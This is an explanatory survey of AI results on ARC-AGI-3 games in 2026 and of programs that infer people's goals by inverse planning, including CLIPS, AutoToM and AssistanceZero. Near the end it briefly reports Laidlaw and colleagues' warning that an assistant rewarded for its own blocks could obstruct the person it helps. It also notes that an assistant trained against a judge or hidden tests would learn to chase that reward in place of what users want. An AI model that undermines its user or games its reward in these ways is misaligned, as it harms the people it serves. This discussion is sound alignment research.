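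OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games again with two changes. The model kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record became too long, it summarised the older material instead of losing it. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard harness.

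The model and the games stayed the same, so this is good evidence that poor memory caused part of the failure. OpenAI gives one score for the two changes together, so their separate effects are unclear. Memory can't have been the only problem. In ka59, Opus 4.7 carried a mistaken idea from the first level to the second, and a better memory would have preserved the mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% was also still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

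Claude Opus 5 made a similar jump without any change to the harness, scoring 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before. It translated some of the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A short equation fits easily in a note, so the model can keep it even when the harness discards everything except notes.

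### GPT-6 Astra overtakes the human baseline

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the standard harness. ARC Prize also tested it with a "provider adapter", which uses the company's own features for keeping private reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

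| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. That baseline is the median of only the people who finished the level. Even Astra's score of 62.7% is above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, and the games were harder. Ordinary players therefore lost their lead on these games between late July and early September 2026, whichever harness is used.

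People still solved the games far more cheaply. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The model's low score at low effort in the standard harness looks odd, since it scored twice as high with no private reasoning. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do just enough reasoning in private that the harness discards the useful part.

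ARC Prize found a compact shorthand that Astra had invented for the games in the notes the model chose to carry forward. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan for moving two mechanisms, identified by their colour numbers, in steps that must happen in order. Another records that on turn 5 the player was at position (24, 20), facing west and carrying nothing. Other notes list the rules of a game or where to click to operate its controls.

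ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in an experimental harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards and patrols, the model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, and later added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so these runs are a poor comparison with people. But the model built, without being told to, much the same combination of simulator and planner that the designers of EMPA built by hand.

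### Results in December 2026

ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, with the provider adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
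| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The table in ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, without naming the harness. Many smaller or cheaper models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 10.05% in September. Several of them do well on ARC-AGI-2, an older test of inferring a rule from a few fixed examples, on which DeepSeek's model scored 78.1%. Evidently a model can be good at inferring rules from examples chosen for it and still be poor at exploring a game to discover its rules.

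Entrants in the open competition had to use models that run without internet access on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Its earlier entry, "The Duck", won a prize for the best open solution in June. That program turned each game into data that a small model could examine by writing Python code. ARC Prize (2026) reports the team's surprising finding that the model played worse with hand-designed tools than when it improvised.

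*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which was separate from the ranking that decided the prize. The model tests ideas about a game by making short series of moves. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code, so it can still consult them after the conversation has grown too long. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, none of which was decisive on its own.

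### Did the harness or the model earn the score?

Astra's best score was about 37 points higher in the adapter than in the standard harness, which started an argument about what had improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. Many reports also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness.

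The models improved greatly even under comparable test conditions. In the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached only 38.3% on the easier public games when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder games with the same kinds of memory. It makes little sense to split the credit between model and memory in fixed shares, because memory helps a model more when its conclusions are correct.

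A fair comparison also depends on what the harness supplies. The provider adapter contains no information about the games and only preserves what the model has worked out. Human testers could also remember their own reasoning, so in this respect the adapter puts the model in much the same position as them. Other harnesses supply more, including one the Foundation built that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

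Harnesses that researchers designed with some of the games in mind fall between these extremes. The Foundation hired researchers to develop general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. A good result with such a harness may not carry over to other games. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but ARC Prize's table still lists that model at 30.16%.

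ARC Prize first refused to use provider-specific settings in its official scores because it wanted every model to face the same conditions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now publishes scores both with those settings and with the standard harness, though it still thinks that a future AI with general intelligence should succeed in the standard harness. In April, it had predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' models, as happened when models learned to reason step by step without a special prompt. If so, what counts as part of the model rather than the harness will keep changing.

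With either harness, the models may have had help from training, because the companies could have trained them on many similar games without seeing the hidden ones. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. Such practice would make the games more familiar to the models than they seem, though human testers had presumably played other video games too.

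### What had been missing

Lake and colleagues argued in 2016 that learning programs lacked models of the world that they could use to explain, imagine and plan. The failures of spring 2026 support part of that diagnosis. Language models by then had learned a great deal about games and could detect what their moves did. That put them well ahead of a DQN, but they had trouble combining their observations into rules general enough to plan with, and the standard harness made them lose much of what they had worked out.

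GPT-5.6 Sol provides the clearest evidence, because different researchers tested it on the same public games under three conditions. It scored 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the score to 95.35% with a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model decide what the objects are, write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan.

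The difference between 38.3% and 95.35% suggests that an explicit, tested world model helps a lot even when memory is already good. Part of the difference has other causes, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, and Schema changes how the model checks its plans as well as how it writes down rules. Running Schema without the written program would be a better test of the world model's effect.

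The evidence is weaker for GPT-6 Astra. It wrote symbolic notes when it succeeded, but ARC Prize didn't test whether its score would fall without them. In the adapter, where Astra did best, much of its reasoning is hidden from outsiders. It may use the same kind of rules there, or it may need them less because it can remember how it reached each conclusion.

Leading models seem to have had less trouble with planning than with understanding the games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people, even on games they could solve. For WorldCoder, by contrast, the hard part of Sokoban was planning with the rules it had learned.

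A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what counts as winning, usually from the layout and the effects of its own moves rather than by watching another agent choose between rewards and costs. Some games include guards and patrols, but a player can often predict them from simple rules of movement. The models caught up with people at forward planning, which didn't require a theory of other minds, so their scores provide little evidence about whether they can infer somebody's goal.

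### Long commercial games

Some models did well on commercial games while still failing at ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, beat the card game Slay the Spire, and solved the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Anthropic's Fable 5 also finished FireRed with a simple harness that gave it screenshots, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

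FireRed has a long chain of sub-goals, since the player has to win eight badges before the final battles. It is also a remake of a famous game with many guides, and a model that has read them knows most of the sub-goals in advance. Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. The model beat one of the game's random daily challenges. But a sequel shares many rules with the original, and a single win doesn't show how often the model would succeed or how it compares with people.

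Wasted moves also matter less in these games. A player who wanders around FireRed for hours can still finish it, but wandering like that would ruin a score on ARC-AGI-3. This helps explain why one model could complete a long adventure and still do badly on short puzzles. The harness is another likely reason, because developers usually adapt it to the model when they want the model to finish a commercial game.

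In Pokémon battles, Slay the Spire and ARC-AGI-3, nothing happens until the player chooses. A real-time game would carry on while the model was thinking, and the results so far don't show how well it would cope. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed goals and no element of chance. ARC-AGI-3 lets a player learn what kills it by dying and trying the same level again. NetHack, a dungeon game with random levels and permanent death, would test how well a model plays without that option.

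## Programming the calculus into a machine

Winning a puzzle game shows that a program can pursue its own goal. Programs that infer someone else's goal came earlier. Baker and colleagues were running inverse planning on a computer by 2005, but these early programs worked only in tiny worlds with a few possible goals. Researchers have since tried to make such programs fast and general enough to help a person in the middle of a task.

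### The parts of the program

In a task called Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and an observer tries to guess the word before it is finished. The program that *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* uses as an exact observer has five parts:

- a list of possible goals, in this case the 145 to 807 English words that the blocks can spell, with common words more probable at the start
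- a world model, which consists of the rules for picking up and stacking blocks
- a planner, which estimates how many moves each word still needs and may spend only 100 search steps each time it runs
- a noise model, the usual choice rule with β = 1
- an inference routine, which updates the probability of each word by Bayes' rule after every move

Researchers supply nearly all of this by hand. The program learns only the word frequencies from data, and it wouldn't work in a kitchen without a new list of goals and new rules.

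### Planning for every goal

The planner takes most of the computing time because it must run for every possible goal. Persiani and Hellström use ordinary planning software for this in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. For each goal, the software finds the lowest-cost plan from the start, then the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions seen so far. Dividing the first cost by the second gives a ratio R, which is 1 if the actions fit the goal perfectly and falls as they become more wasteful. The probability of the actions is proportional to exp(R/τ), where τ sets the amount of noise.

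Suppose goals A and B each cost 10 to reach from the start. A plan that includes the observed actions still costs 10 for A but costs 20 for B, so R is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. With τ = 0.25 and equal priors, A has a probability of 88%. This calculation requires four plans, two for each goal. With 20 goals and 50 observed actions, the program must compute 20 plans from the start and another 1,000 that include the observed actions, one per goal after each action.

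In Block Words, the computation required grows in proportion to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B is the planning budget and T is the number of moves. If the planner runs after every move, 800 words, a budget of 100 and ten moves take 800,000 search steps. The number of steps rises linearly with G, but G can grow very quickly, since a few extra blocks can spell hundreds more words.

SIPS saves time by limiting the planner's budget. The planner in Block Words saves time by reusing earlier work, starting each search from the estimates it made after the previous move. Ying and colleagues went further in their treasure game. They computed in advance the posteriors for every path a figure could take and stored them, which is practical only on small maps.

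Sampling saves more computation. Like SIPS, the program follows only a few goals at a time, but it also gets new candidates from cues. In Block Words, the cue is a partly built word. After seeing "ink", the program can use a simple model of English spelling to generate "pink" with very little computation. It then checks the candidate by inverse planning. If the agent puts a t on top of the p, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to remove the t to spell it. The program also divides each new candidate's weight by the probability of generating it from the cue, so that a word isn't favoured just because it is generated often.

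With two new candidates after each of ten moves, the planner needs at most about 12,800 search steps instead of 800,000, even if it simulates every candidate from the first move.

The sampling program's guesses were also closer to people's. One hundred adults typed their guesses as they watched 16 towers go up, and the researchers measured how much these overlapped with each program's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.35 for the program with two samples, 0.31 for the exact calculation over all words, and 0.30 for cues without inverse planning. The guesses of two groups of people overlapped by 0.44, so even the best program did not fully match people. When the first few moves were misleading, both people and the two-sample program held on to wrong guesses such as "atom" and "custom" for too long.

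### Language models inside the calculation

A spelling model can suggest words, but most tasks lack a comparable source of cues. Language models can suggest goals for almost any situation describable in words. They can also estimate how likely an action is given a goal, which replaces the planner. They can list what else the agent could have done, as they do for Chen and colleagues. Bayes' rule then combines the results.

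BIP-ALM, an early hybrid of this kind from 2024, used a language model to estimate the probability of a person's actions under each hypothesis about their goals and beliefs. LIMP, from the same year, extended the approach to people who help, hinder or talk to each other. In both systems, researchers decided beforehand which mental states mattered and how they were connected.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the program make that decision. Given a story and a question, AutoToM works as follows:

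1. A language model picks out the events, actions and remarks, and proposes the fewest mental states that could answer the question, such as a belief and what the person saw.
2. It suggests a few possible values for each state. The program discards the unlikely ones.
3. The language model estimates each separate probability, for example that someone who believes the roses are fresh would start arranging them.
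4. Bayesian inference combines these estimates into a probability for each answer.
5. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or an earlier event and tries again.

The last step uses its own utility calculation, which gives a higher reward for a more certain answer and subtracts a penalty for each added mental state. Entropy measures the uncertainty, and is 0.67 for a 60–40 split between two answers and 0.20 for a 95–5 split. If adding a belief to the model moves the split from 60–40 to 95–5 and the penalty is 0.1, the program keeps the belief.

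The usual tests consist of questions about what characters want or believe. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM present scenes in video and text, and MuMA-ToM also asks what one person thinks about another. All the systems below used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their language model:

| System | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44.0% | 63.6% |
| BIP-ALM | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| LIMP | | 76.6% |
| AutoToM | 75.5% | 81.4% |
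| AutoToM with mental states chosen by people | 79.8% | 84.0% |
| PIP-ToM | 95.0% | 92.6% |

BIP-ALM did well on one test but worse than plain GPT-4o on the other, which shows the risk of fixing the structure by hand. AutoToM beat GPT-4o on both and averaged 80.9% over five tests, compared with GPT-4o's 63.4%. It still sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses or leaves out relevant mental states, and each question takes many calls to the language model.

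*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes PIP-ToM, which keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, done or heard. In the paper's example, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, but he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she believed the magazine was there, but was probably misleading him if she believed it was on the table. Her remark is evidence about her intentions, but for Kevin it is only a report that may be false. PIP-ToM raises or lowers each probability in the calculation according to who had access to the evidence and what it can support. In a controlled test where an object moved while a character wasn't looking, keeping separate records raised accuracy about the character's belief from 22% to 99%.

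That test is about beliefs, and the gain in goal inference was smaller. Removing the part that matches evidence to the question lowered accuracy on MuMA-ToM's questions about social goals from 84.3% to 67.7%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these comparisons don't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would benefit as much.

Calling a language model dozens of times is too slow for a helper that has to keep up with somebody. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, therefore use inverse planning to train a small model, which afterwards answers in a single pass. The model sees a person's actions and writes down several hypotheses mᵢ, each with a probability qᵢ. A planner or a larger language model then estimates how likely the actions were under each hypothesis, and the small model receives the reward

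reward = Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose likelihood times prior is 0.4 for one hypothesis and 0.1 for the only other. Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that outputs those probabilities scores −0.69, while one that outputs 100% and 0%, or 50% for each, scores −0.92. Training raises the score, so it pushes the model towards the Bayesian answer, even though the model is never given what the person wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that their small models were both more accurate and faster than methods that run the full calculation each time. Their program still uses the calculus, but only during training.

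Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used a hybrid on a physical robot too, in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*. A person and a robot built a structure together from coloured pieces, each knowing only what it should look like from their own side. For each view the person might have been given, a language model predicted what the person would do and compared the prediction with what they did. The pairs needed 5.2 steps on average with this inference and 6.4 without it. With only five participants, the difference could easily be due to chance.

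### When to guess and when to ask

A robot that knows what its partner probably wants still has to decide what to do. The standard description of this problem is the assistance game. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), Fern and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as a "hidden-goal MDP" and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human H and an assistant R. Both players' actions affect the next state, and they share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ is the goal and comes from a set Θ of possible goals with a prior probability for each.

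Only the human knows θ. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant's success depends on the reward it is trying to infer, so it benefits both from learning more about θ and from acting on what it knows.

Suppose a robot is helping a woman in a kitchen and assigns a 60% probability to her making pancakes and 40% to her making soup. Fetching the right ingredients now would save her 6 units of effort. Fetching the wrong ones would get in her way and add 8 units. If the robot waits until she opens a cupboard, it can identify the dish with 90% accuracy, but by then fetching the right ingredients would save her only 4 units. Asking her would take 1 unit of her attention, and she would answer truthfully. The robot could also put out a bowl, which would save her 2 units with either dish.

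| Robot's choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Fetch the pancake ingredients | 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4 |
| Put out a bowl | 2 |
| Wait, then fetch | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 8 = 2.8 |
| Ask, then fetch | 6 − 1 = 5 |

Guessing is the worst of the four options, even though the robot's guess is more likely right than wrong. It beats asking only when the robot is more than 93% sure of the dish. If the woman is on the phone and a question would lower the shared reward by 4 units instead of 1, asking is worth only 2 and the robot should wait. The robot doesn't need a separate rule about being polite or cautious, because the reward already accounts for interruptions and mistakes.

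Ying and colleagues' model of the treasure game makes a similar comparison for a player with its own goal. For each guess about the other figure's goal, the model simulates how long the player would have to watch and how much searching would remain. It then compares the average total with what setting off at once would take.

Work on language-model assistants now applies the same idea to conversation. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes the value of a question as how much its answer improves later decisions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the assistant can ask, answer or act, and either side can end the conversation. Like a real assistant, the one in the game has to plan with an imperfect model of the user. Laidlaw and colleagues argue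 that chatbot training usually discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly, and a question is rarely the most pleasing reply on its own.

### Instructions that depend on context

People also tell their helpers what to do, but they leave a lot out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, a helper that combines a person's words with their actions.

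CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and sometimes mentions a small part of it. For each goal, it works out such a joint plan, lists the instructions that the person might give to carry it out, and has a language model estimate how likely the actual words would be for each instruction. It multiplies this by the probability of the person's movements to get a posterior over the goals. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

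best action = the action a that minimises Σ P(goal | words, movements) × cost(a, goal)

In the game with doors, keys and gems, a player asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys. CLIPS picks the one that would help the player reach the gem they seem to be heading for. In a simulated household, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and CLIPS infers that three of each are needed.

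The program must also avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. An assistant that has stood still could infer that the joint plan doesn't need it, conclude that the person's goal requires no help, and keep standing still. CLIPS prevents this by updating its beliefs only on the person's words and movements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 problems with gems and 25 in the household. For the gems, they also asked 100 people to judge what the player wanted and how the robot should help. GPT-4V was a version of GPT-4 that could read images:

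| Helper | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Same, household | Plan length compared with CLIPS, gems | Same, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uses only the words | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Uses only the movements | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | | | |
| People | 0.67 | | | |

No helper could reach 1.00 on the true goal, because some problems fit several goals equally well. CLIPS's estimates of the goal correlated with people's at 0.93, and its choices of how to help at 0.96. The plan lengths are weaker evidence of how useful CLIPS would be, because the "person" it helped was a program that followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes.

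CLIPS can help without knowing the goal. When a player asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems, much as the kitchen robot could put out a bowl. But it can't decide to ask what the goal is, because its formula compares actions as if the goal will be known after the next move, and so gives no value to gathering information. To fix this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over the helper's future beliefs, which takes a lot more computation.

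### Building a house that the helper can't see

CLIPS goes through every possible goal, which works for four gems or a dozen household tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted an assistant that could help when there are too many possible goals to list. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change.

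PPO, the standard model-free method, learned almost nothing useful. An untrained assistant mostly puts blocks in the wrong places, so early in training it mainly learns to leave the building alone. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant then uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. The method extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, to a game where the score depends on something the player can't see.

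With a simulated person who left some of each house unfinished, these were the averages over 1,000 new houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The program did just as well without searching, using only what its network had learned, so most of the benefit of planning came during training, as with MindZero.

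Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

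### Planners that don't behave like people

To train such an assistant, researchers need a simulated person for it to practise with. If people act roughly as the calculus assumes, a program that maximises reward with some noise should be a good stand-in. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight stand-ins with recordings of real players, including these four:

| Simulated person | Error in predicting people's moves | House completed after 10 minutes |
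|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates players and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The two reward maximisers built far too fast and predicted people's moves badly, and the assistants that trained with them were the worst. This is a serious problem for programming the calculus with a standard planner and a value for β. The imitator made realistic moves, but its small errors added up and it fell behind. The best assistants trained with the last kind of stand-in, which searches for rewarding moves but favours those that people tend to make.

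The calculus therefore needed data about people, but planning still contributed something that imitation lacked. Recordings of 18 building sessions by five players were enough. Unlike the agents in SIPS, none of the eight stand-ins had a randomly limited search budget, so a more realistic planner might do better than these reward maximisers. The result matters less for the calculus as a theory of how people interpret others.

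### Goals outside the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses it is given. If the true goal is not among them, the program can assign a high probability to a wrong one. Suppose someone makes a sequence of four moves that has a probability of 0.001 under goal A and 0.0001 under goal B. Both goals explain the moves badly, but with equal priors the program gives A a probability of 91%.

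A simple remedy is to add a "something else" hypothesis. If it has a prior of 10%, and under it the person is equally likely to make any of four moves at each step, the four observed moves have a probability of about 0.004 under it. The probability of A then drops to 51% and that of "something else" rises to 44%, which gives a helper good reason to ask. The program can now detect that its list is inadequate, but not what is missing.

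Programs that propose goals as they go deal with more of the problem. The Block Words sampler can start with no candidates at all, and AutoToM can suggest any goal that a language model can put into words. AssistanceZero predicts each block separately, so it doesn't need a list of houses. But the sampler gives no probability to words outside its dictionary, and AssistanceZero was trained only on houses, so it might well misread the goal of someone building a maze. Unlike a silent observer, a helper that can ask questions can get around these limits by asking the person what they want.

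### Values without a common scale

Even with a complete list and a realistic planner, the calculus assumes that a single number can rank everything a person might want. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on CLIPS, and three co-authors reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that some human values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them, and that a list of preferences leaves out the meaning of the values behind those preferences.

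Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near a sick parent, and she thinks neither option is better. If they had exactly the same utility, an extra $100 in salary would decide it, and for most people it plainly wouldn't. So neither option is better and they aren't equal, but a utility function must either rank one higher or rank them equally. An observer who uses the calculus would see her hesitate and conclude that she values the two about equally. A machine that accepted this conclusion might mistakenly try to help by adding some small advantage to one option.

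One could reply that the calculus was never meant to describe a person's whole life. CLIPS uses it to infer which gem a player wants, and measuring effort and success on the same scale does little harm in that task. This reply works for the programs described so far, but not for a machine that advises people on careers or medical treatment.

A designer could also keep the values separate. The machine would score each action for family and for career, try a wide range of weights, and act by itself only if the same action scored best under all of them. Finding cheap flights home might pass this test, but accepting the job would not. The drawback is that the machine must often leave the choice to the person, though that seems right in this example.

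Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a bigger change, in which AI systems follow standards that suit their role, such as assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. Such a system would still need to infer goals, because an assistant can't apply its standards to a request without knowing what the person is trying to do. But the inferred goal would be one of several things that determine its behaviour, and the system might decline to help with some goals it had fully understood.

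### Knowing a goal and sharing it

A machine can use inverse planning to infer what someone wants, but inferring a goal doesn't make the machine help. CLIPS helps because its designers programmed it to minimise the person's expected cost. If they had programmed it to maximise that cost, it could use the same posterior to choose which doors to keep locked. Persiani and Hellström describe planners that model an observer's inferences to make a robot's goal obvious to a partner, and others that do so to hide the goal from an opponent.

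In an assistance game, the two players share a reward by definition, and even a small departure from this can matter. While trying to get PPO to learn, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks instead of for both players' blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Guessing the blueprint more accurately would only make the assistant more effective at this.

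Supporters of assistance games reply that the sharing is the point of the method. An assistant whose reward depends on what the person really wants gains nothing by tricking them into approving bad work. This is an advantage over training on approval, but only if somebody can calculate the reward. The calculation is easy in Minecraft because the researchers have the blueprint and can count the blocks.

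Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing something similar for language models. A simulated user would receive a written task that the assistant can't see, and another language model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would benefit from finding bugs that the user had missed. The assistant would learn to pursue whatever the judge or the tests reward, even if that differs from what users want.

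## Whether trained networks infer goals without being given the calculus

Every program in the previous section got some part of the calculus from its designers. Even MindZero, which answers without a planner, learned from one. Lake and colleagues' criticism of the DQN suggests that a network that has seen only behaviour, or only text, should do badly at inferring goals, for much the same reason that the DQN did badly at Frostbite.

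### The argument from planning

The argument that connects the two failures has four steps:

1. To infer a goal, an observer has to predict what an agent with each possible goal would do.
2. Predicting this takes a planner.
3. A network that has learned only from reward, or from patterns in data, has no planner.
4. Such a network should therefore fail both at inferring goals and at tasks built from sub-goals.

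The first step describes how Bayes' rule works, but a network could learn to go straight from actions to goals. In an earlier example, an agent went around a wall that had a gap in it, which 73% of agents bound for A would do and 5% of those bound for B. If a network is trained on the routes and destinations of 100 agents of each kind, 78 of them go around the wall, and 73 of those reach A. The network therefore learns to give A a probability of 94% when an agent goes around, which matches the inverse planner's answer but involves no planning.

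Once somebody closes the gap, every agent has to go around. The planner's answer then falls to 50%, but the network's stays at 94% until it has data from enough agents on the new map. A network trained on thousands of maps might also get this right. Researchers call this approach amortised inference, because the work of the calculation goes into training instead of into each answer.

The second step is also too strong. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study, a network that imitated recorded players predicted people's moves far better than the reward-maximising planners did. The third step holds for a DQN but not for the leading language models of late 2026, which solve ARC-AGI-3. The two abilities also don't always go together. Agent57 learned Montezuma's Revenge without a planner and without representing anyone else's goal.

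These objections do not rule out a narrower prediction. A network without a planner should infer goals well in situations like those it was trained on, and badly when the obstacles, rules or costs change.

### AGENT

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, built a test around such changes. Liu, Spelke, Tenenbaum and Ullman were among the authors, and many of the 8,400 animations are based on infant experiments. In each trial, a program watches one or more videos of an agent moving among walls, ramps and gaps. It then sees the same agent do something expected or something surprising. There are four scenarios, with these surprising endings:

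- Goal preferences: the agent goes to the object it passed up before.
- Action efficiency: the agent takes a detour around or over an obstacle that is no longer in the way.
- Unobserved constraints: the agent jumps behind a screen, which then falls to reveal nothing worth jumping over.
- Cost and reward: the agent chooses an object for which it would cross only an easy obstacle over one for which it crossed a harder obstacle.

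The program's surprise score is the distance between the path it predicts for the agent and the path in the video. It gets a pair of videos right if the surprising one has the higher score, so random guessing is right half the time on average.

One of the two programs, ToMnet-G, extends a 2018 network for "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. One part of the network compresses the first videos into a list of numbers that describes the agent, and another combines this list with the new scene to predict a path. It has no built-in rewards or costs. The other program, BIPaCK, has a physics engine, a planner, a reward for each object and a cost based on force. Both programs received the exact positions of everything in the scene, so neither had to recognise objects from pixels.

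| Left out of training | Network, all scenarios | Planner, all scenarios | Network, cost and reward | Planner, cost and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 96% | 89% | 95% |
| One type of trial | 65% | 94% | 48% | 94% |
| A whole scenario | 71% | 94% | 75% | 92% |

A single human judge averaged 91% overall and 87% on cost and reward. The network matched people on familiar types of trial and fell well below them on the others. In one type, the surprising video shows the agent passing through a solid wall. A network that had not trained on this type scored 5%, so its predictions were nearly always closer to the impossible path than to the possible one.

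The trials on cost and reward come in two types. In the first, the obstacles in the final video are equal or absent, so the only clue to the agent's preference is how much effort it was willing to make for each object earlier. In the second, a harder obstacle stands in front of the less valued object, so a program can succeed by predicting that the agent will take the easier path. When training included no trials from this scenario, the network scored 55% on the first type and 95% on the second. It had learned to expect easy paths, and inferred almost nothing from the effort the agent had been willing to make.

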